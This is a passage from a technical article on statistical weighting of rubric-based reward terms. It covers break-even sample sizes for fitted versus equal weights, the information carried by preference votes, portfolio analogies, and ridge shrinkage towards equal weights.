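| PointRubric | Network with 609 parameters | 2,200 pairs | – | Yes | No | No | Fitted, narrowly |

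The number of observations per weight partly explains when fitted weights beat equal ones. Fitted weights did better with 78 patients per weight and with 187 pairs per weight, and worse with nine students and with 14 votes. But they also did worse with 37 students per weight and better with 47 pairs. Only REMOR trained policies on both kinds of weights, and it is a poor test because its reward terms have unequal scales.

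### A break-even sample size

Suppose an outcome is the weighted sum of K standardised terms plus noise with variance σ². The true weights are β_k, and every pair of terms has the same correlation ρ. If someone uses weights that differ from the true ones by γ_k, the predictions gain an extra error. Wainer gives the variance of this error as γᵀRγ, where R is the correlation matrix of the terms. When all the correlations are equal, it becomes

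(1 − ρ) Σ γ_k² + ρ (Σ γ_k)².

Now give every term the mean of the true weights, β̄. The errors add up to zero, the second part disappears, and equal weighting costs

V = (1 − ρ) Σ (β_k − β̄)².

(Wainer writes that correlation between predictors makes the loss smaller, but this needs the errors to cancel out roughly. If nine weights are all too high by 0.05, the loss is 0.02 with uncorrelated terms and 0.11 with a correlation of 0.5.)

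Least squares, the usual method of regression, has no such fixed cost but has to estimate K weights. If the terms are normally distributed, its average loss on new cases is σ²K/(n − K − 1), where n is the number of observations. Equal weighting also estimates one number, the common size of the weights, which costs about σ²/n. The extra cost of estimating the differences between the weights is therefore about (K − 1)σ²/n, and fitted weights catch up at

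n ≈ (K − 1)σ² / V.

Suppose nine terms have a correlation of 0.5, the outcome has a variance of 1, and the true weights average 0.10. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, they might be evenly spaced from 0.02 to 0.18. Their squared differences from the mean add up to 9 × 0.0025 = 0.0225, so V is 0.011. The terms explain 46% of the outcome's variance, which leaves 0.54 for σ². The formula puts the break-even at 383 observations, and solving the equation without the approximations gives about 390. If the standard deviation is 0.10, V is four times as large and the break-even falls to about 100.

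These figures illustrate how the break-even works but are not a rule for real rewards. They assume a linear outcome, independent observations, equal correlations, new cases from the same population, and a regression with no penalty.

 

Preference votes push the numbers up, because they carry less information than measured outcomes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the paper behind PointRubric, makes a related point about rubrics: labels for each criterion determine which response wins, but the winner doesn't reveal which criteria it satisfied. The loss of information can be worked out for the nine-term example. Suppose a voter sees both outcomes, noise included, and always picks the higher. Such a vote carries about half as much information about the weights as a measurement of the gap between the two outcomes would, so the break-even roughly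 doubles:

| Standard deviation of true weights | V | Measured outcomes needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.005 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | 0.011 | 390 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 0.045 | 100 | 200 |

Votes that aren't independent, like those behind REMOR, raise the numbers further.

The formula also explains why the published rules of thumb disagree. Dawes's 15 to 20 observations per predictor would be 135 to 180 for nine terms, which is right if the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.08. Dana and Dawes advised against using regression weights with fewer than 100 observations per predictor unless the error is likely to be very small, as quoted in Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a statistician's blog post. That would be 900 observations here, which suits true weights with a standard deviation of 0.033.

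Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, used simulated data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Unit weights beat regression only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample was smaller than about 50, conditions Newman considered very restrictive. But the example he prints favors regression unusually strongly. Its three predictors explain 83% of the outcome's variance, far more than in Dawes's data on people, and the best weights are about −0.05, 0.62 and 0.48. With so little noise and such unequal weights, regression should match unit weights after about seven observations.

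A developer can't find the break-even by putting fitted weights into the formula, because noise makes fitted weights more unequal than the true ones. If all nine true weights were exactly 0.10, weights fitted to 130 observations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The formula would then give a break-even of about 120 observations, when no sample would be large enough for fitted weights to beat equal ones. On average, noise adds (K − 1)σ²/(n − K − 1) to the estimate of V. Subtracting this amount removes the bias, but in a small sample the corrected estimate is often too noisy to use and can be negative.

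### From regression and portfolios to reward terms

Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, uses portfolio choice to explain Dawes's equal weights. The two problems have a lot in common, and most of it also applies to reward terms. Investors estimate expected returns from noisy monthly returns, and developers estimate weights from noisy votes and judges' scores. In both cases the terms overlap and there are few observations for each weight. The critical estimation window for portfolios has the same form as the break-even above, the number of quantities to estimate divided by the loss from equal weights.

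However, the 3,000 months that an investor might need are no guide to how many votes a developer needs, because a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 is a very weak signal. Its square is only 0.02, while the terms in the nine-term example explain nearly half of the outcome. Developers can also pay for more votes, an option investors don't have with historical share prices.

Returns also drift as companies and markets change, so a portfolio fitted to the 1990s may be wrong for the 2020s. Votes on a fixed set of responses don't go out of date so easily, but training a policy also causes drift because the policy starts to write different responses. Developers may also deploy it to people whose tastes differ from the voters'.

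Lin and colleagues analyse a similar problem. They ask when a nonlinear pattern learned in one environment, such as a hospital, improves predictions in another. In their simplest case, with no estimation error, using the pattern helps only if more than half of it carries over. The same algebra applies to differences between weights. Let A be the share of the learned differences that carries over to the new voters, and let n* be the break-even sample size, (K − 1)σ²/V. If the mean weight and the mix of responses stay the same, fitted weights beat equal ones when

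A > ½ (1 + n*/n).

For fitted weights to beat equal ones, more than half of the differences between the weights must carry over to the new voters if the developer has unlimited votes, and more than three quarters if the developer has twice the break-even number. Suppose the first voters' true weights are 0.15 for accuracy and 0.05 for clarity, and the new voters' are 0.11 and 0.09. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, so only a fifth of it carries over (A = 0.2), and equal weights predict the new voters' choices better however many votes the developer collects from the first group. The developer can't detect this by randomly splitting the first group's votes. Lin and colleagues recommend holding out each new environment as a whole, which for a developer could mean a separate group of voters or a new type of prompt.

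The most important difference is that success in regression and portfolio problems is defined independently of the weights, whereas the weights in a reward help define success for the policy. An investor using Markowitz's model can later check what the portfolio earned, and psychologists could look up the students' grades. The evidence from those fields therefore applies only when a developer wants to predict votes. If the developer is instead deciding how much accuracy to give up for clarity, there is no number of votes beyond which fitted weights become better than equal ones.

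### Shrinking towards equal weights

A developer who does want to predict votes can use weights between fully fitted and fully equal. Parpart and colleagues found that the evidence from the twenty data sets favours these intermediate weights.

The first step is to fix the signs, so that a higher score is always better. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for "pitfalls", which are faults that a response should avoid. A response scores 0 if it commits the pitfall and 1 if it avoids it. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a formula that also works for scores between 0 and 1. If a is the judge's score for the presence of some feature, the new score is

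u = b + (1 − 2b)a,

where b is 1 for a feature that the response should avoid and 0 for one that it should have. If a judge gives a score of 0.8 for "lectures the user", the response gets 0.2.

The next step is to standardise the terms, using means and standard deviations from one fixed set of responses so that the trade-offs between terms don't shift from batch to batch. If a term barely varies, the developer can set a minimum for the divisor or leave the term out, to avoid magnifying noise as Fan and colleagues did with small reward gains.

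The fit should then use the known signs by ruling out negative weights. Doing this during fitting is better than correcting the weights afterwards, which lowered predictive accuracy for Taechoyotin and Acuna. Ruling out negative weights doesn't prevent one term from getting nearly all the weight, as METEOR did in REMOR-H, so the fit also needs shrinkage.

Ridge regression can be centred on equal weights by choosing the weights that minimise

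‖y − Xw‖² + θ Σ (w_k − w̄)²,

where w̄ is the mean of the weights being fitted. The penalty acts only on the differences between weights and leaves their common size free. As θ grows, the weights become equal. For votes, the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model replaces the squared error:

−Σ log σ(wᵀd_i) + θ Σ (w_k − w̄)²,

where d_i lists the winner's scores minus the loser's for vote i.

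Suppose 100 measured outcomes and two standardised terms with a correlation of 0.5 give regression weights of 0.40 and 0.10. The centred penalty keeps their mean at 0.25 and multiplies the gap between them by 50/(50 + θ), where 50 is n(1 − ρ). Ordinary ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero, behaves differently:

| θ | Shrinking towards equal weights | Shrinking towards zero |
|---|---|---|
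| 0 | 0.400 and 0.100 | 0.400 and 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.325 and 0.175 | 0.263 and 0.113 |
| 200 | 0.280 and 0.220 | 0.137 and 0.077 |
| Very large | 0.250 and 0.250 | Near zero, in a ratio of 3 to 2 |

The 3 to 2 ratio in the last row comes from the terms' correlations with the outcome, 0.45 and 0.30. With a heavy penalty, ordinary ridge regression therefore ends at the correlation weights that Dana and Dawes tested, which are equal only if the correlations are. In Newman's simulations, ordinary ridge regression always predicted better than least squares. That supports shrinkage in general, but he didn't test shrinkage toward equal weights.

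The best amount of shrinkage depends on the break-even sample size. When all the correlations are equal, the expected loss is smallest if the developer keeps a share of about n/(n + n*) of the fitted differences between the weights. At the break-even, this is half. The table applies it to the nine-term example with 130 measured outcomes:

| Standard deviation of true weights | Share of differences kept | Loss, equal weights | Loss, fitted weights | Loss, best shrinkage |
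|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 59% | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.018 |

Shrinkage beats both alternatives in each row, as the best mixture of portfolios did in Tu and Zhou's analysis. But the developer doesn't know n* and has to choose θ by testing several values on held-out votes, from zero up to a value large enough to make the weights equal. Each test should hold out whole prompts and, if possible, whole voters. The developer should then compare the result with equal weights on a final set of votes that wasn't used to choose θ.

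This choice also needs a fair amount of data. If two sets of weights disagree on 10% of pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on 100 votes and 1 point on 1,000. Comparing the probabilities that each set gives to the votes is usually more sensitive than counting correct predictions, but with 100 votes the best θ may still have won by luck. Minimally Sufficient argues that someone with very little data should use all of it for testing and fit nothing. Such a developer could use the votes to check whether equal weights predict better than a single overall score.

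Equal weights are also the right baseline for larger samples. They require no fitting, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues could measure what their fitted weights added only because they had tested equal weights on the same pairs. If criteria overlap, the developer should make them share one term's weight before shrinking any weights towards equality. If the weights will be used to train a policy, the developer should compare equal and fitted weights again, using new votes on the trained policy's responses.
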